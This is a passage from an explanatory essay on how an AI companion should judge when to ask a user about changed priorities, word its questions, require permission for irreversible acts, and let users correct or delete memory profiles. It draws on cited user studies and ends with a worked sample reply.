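A large enough harm figure should in principle cover this, but the result would depend on very small probabilities that the companion can't estimate well. Suppose accepting the job by mistake would cause a harm of 40, and the companion puts the chance that her priorities have changed at 2 per cent. The expected harm of acting on the old value is then 0.8, low enough that the companion would accept without asking. If the true chance were 5 per cent, the expected harm would be 2 and it should have asked, but a few emails aren't enough evidence to tell 2 per cent from 5.

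The companion should need Ines's permission for irreversible acts, however sure it is. *Proactive Service Agents* describes a system that keeps permissions in a ledger, separate from its beliefs, and changes the ledger only when a grant is verified. A companion that is 99 per cent sure Ines will decline could draft the letter but not send it without her permission. Ines could give permission in advance through a standing instruction, but it would cover only the kind of act she had in mind at the time.

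### How well assistants judge when to ask

Current assistants often ask too little. In their MemPABench test, Li and colleagues found that assistants without memory picked the behaviour the user preferred 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with 45.2 per cent for random choice. A text file of notes raised this to 59.2 per cent. Assistants did worst on preferences about how to request information and handle several topics at once, scoring 34 to 44 per cent. Even when told that a user wanted to be asked for missing details, they often guessed instead.

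An assistant can also ask for something it could have looked up. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search old records, ask a busy person, or get on with other work. If r is the chance that the records contain the answer, and s is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

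rs(1 − s)^k ÷ (1 − r + r(1 − s)^k)

If r is 0.5 and s is 0.6, the first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17 per cent chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8 per cent chance. So an agent should usually search once or twice and then ask. Wang and colleagues also let the agent ask while it carries on with other work, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

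Before asking Ines anything, the companion could check whether she has already discussed moving abroad, or whether her brother has ever looked after their father. But the model was built for facts such as a delivery deadline, and a search can't find a view Ines hasn't formed yet.

In the same model, the best question to ask first depends on all the others waiting for the same person. Ines has limited patience too, so a companion that has just asked about her diet and her holiday should perhaps ask about the promotion another day, unless the firm needs an answer. Timing also matters because badly timed interruptions harm people's work and take time to recover from, according to experiments from 2004 and 2008 cited in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026).

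None of this research covers how often to ask someone about their values. A sensible default would be to ask only when a decision depends on the answer, store the answer, and not ask again until a new decision or a major event. An annual review of the person's priorities would be easier to schedule, but most of the answers would not affect any decision.

### How to word the question

The wording of a question can influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form a preference when someone asks for it. In a classic experiment, people liked a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, although the odds were the same. Stated preferences also depend on whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

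"Would you give up a promotion to be near your father?" and "Would you leave your father for a promotion?" describe much the same choice, but Ines might answer them differently. Her answer could stay in the record for years, so the companion should store the question with it.

Open questions are less likely to suggest an answer, but they take more effort. In *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), people clarifying what a computer program should do answered multiple-choice questions 38 per cent more accurately than questions that asked them to supply the output. Those questions had right answers, though, and a list of possible priorities could lead Ines to pick one she had never considered. The companion could start with an open question and offer a few possibilities only if she gets stuck, telling her that none of them might fit.

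Even a well-worded question can make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a flat, each with three firm requirements. An assistant first asked half of the people two questions about their preferences. Each person then received three answers, two of which broke a requirement.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking and accepted more answers unchanged, including wrong ones. They were most likely to accept a mistake in a part of the task that the questions had covered. In the whole sample, 143 people had said they always or often compare options and check details when using AI.

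If the companion asks Ines about her father, she may look less closely at its advice about him. The companion could reduce this risk by listing its assumptions next to the advice, such as "I'm assuming the treatment lasts until June."

### Reading, correcting and deleting the profile

A companion can ask whether its profile of a person is right, but the person can also check it by reading the summary pages in current products. Users have little say, though, in what goes into the profile. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 memories from ChatGPT users who had donated their data. Users had asked for only 4 per cent of them, and ChatGPT had saved the rest without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 4.64 per cent of 7,051 memory updates. Neither figure shows how many people open the settings and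 correct an entry, which is what a designer would most want to know.

People recognise some errors when they see them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that drew conclusions about 18 people from their ChatGPT histories. The participants rated 215 of them, judging 77.2 per cent accurate and 10.2 per cent both inaccurate and uncomfortable to read. One participant had pasted in a job advert, and the tool treated a detail in it as a fact about that person. It treated another participant's one-off request as a habit.

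The 77.2 per cent figure may be too high, because people readily accept descriptions of themselves. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that people tended to believe made-up AI predictions about themselves when the predictions were positive. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with an AI for a month and then saw a map of what seemed to matter to them. Eighteen agreed it was accurate. Yet when the AI predicted the same people's answers to a values questionnaire, it overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition.

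The companion's record may contain many errors. *The Personalization Mirage* gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and asked them for things like a gift idea or a description of the person's flat. Depending on the model, 35 to 49 per cent of the claims about the person lacked proper support. Some of the tasks practically required guessing, so a companion with years of evidence should do better. But users are likely to miss a wrong guess that sounds plausible. Showing the evidence next to each entry would help, since Ines can judge "turned down six weekend requests" more easily than "values family".

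When Ines does find an entry she wants to change, she needs three different controls:

- **Correct** is for something that was never true. The companion should replace the entry and redo any conclusions it drew from it.
- **Mark as past** is for something that was true once. The companion keeps the entry with its dates but stops using it as a guide to the present.
- **Delete** is for something she doesn't want the companion to have. The entry, its source and everything derived from them should go.

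Marking a period as past is the best way to handle changing values, and users have asked for something similar. One participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) wanted to block certain memories and reactivate them later, because people's feelings about the past change. One of Guo and colleagues' interviewees wanted to mark entries as outdated.

Once her father's treatment is over, Ines could mark those months as past so that the companion no longer treats her refusals from that time as typical of her. The software should then leave entries from those months out of the model's input unless she asks how her priorities have changed.

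Some people would rather keep certain things out of the record entirely. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 cases in which people wanted an AI to forget something they had told it. They sorted these into 15 categories, which include moments of emotional vulnerability as well as the usual sensitive data. They then built a system that lets users choose categories in advance and keeps matching conversations out of memory. The 15 people who tried it found it more usable and trustworthy than deleting entries afterwards. For Ines, though, a rule against storing emotional conversations could remove the best evidence that her old sentence is out of date. The companion should explain this when she sets the rule.

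### A reply to Ines

When Ines asks what she should do about the promotion, the companion could reply:

> I don't want to tell you to take it or turn it down yet, because I'm not sure what matters most to you right now. What makes you want to go, and what makes you want to stay? If one of those things could be fixed, would it change your answer? If the timing is difficult with your father's treatment, you could ask the firm when it needs a decision and whether the start date can move. I can draft that email now. It wouldn't commit you to anything, and I won't send it unless you tell me to. I also have some things you've said about work over the years. I'd like to hear what you think first, but you can see them whenever you want. If you'd rather just go through the details of the offer, we can do that instead.

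The reply doesn't recommend an answer. With a 0.51 probability of a change and a harm of 10 either way, the expected harms of the three options are 5.1, 4.9 and 1. The reply also leaves out "Congratulations" because that would hint that she should be pleased.

The question covers both sides and what could be fixed. Asking what could be fixed helps to separate new circumstances from new values, and it also works if the real reason is exhaustion or her manager.

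**The reply mentions her father once, in connection with timing.** This is a compromise, because naming him may steer her a little, but leaving him out would make the suggestion about the start date seem arbitrary. The reply doesn't mention the refusals or try to explain them. If Ines had asked the companion not to bring up her father, it should leave him out. It could still suggest the email, since anyone with a job offer might want to know the deadline.

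The companion offers a step she can reverse. Asking about dates keeps both options open, and the companion can draft the email while she thinks, but it needs her permission to send it.

The companion tells her that it has her old statements but doesn't quote them before she answers. If she read "My career comes first" beforehand, she might repeat it or argue with it. Knowing that the old statements exist lets her decide when to see them.

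**It gives her a way out.** She can ignore the questions and still get help with the offer.

The companion's next step depends on her answer. If she would go once someone could look after her father, it can help her look for care and press for a later start. If she no longer wants that kind of life, it can help her decline, then show her the sentence from age 30 and ask whether to mark it as past. If she doesn't know, it should record her current priorities as unknown and leave the subject alone until the firm replies or she brings it up.
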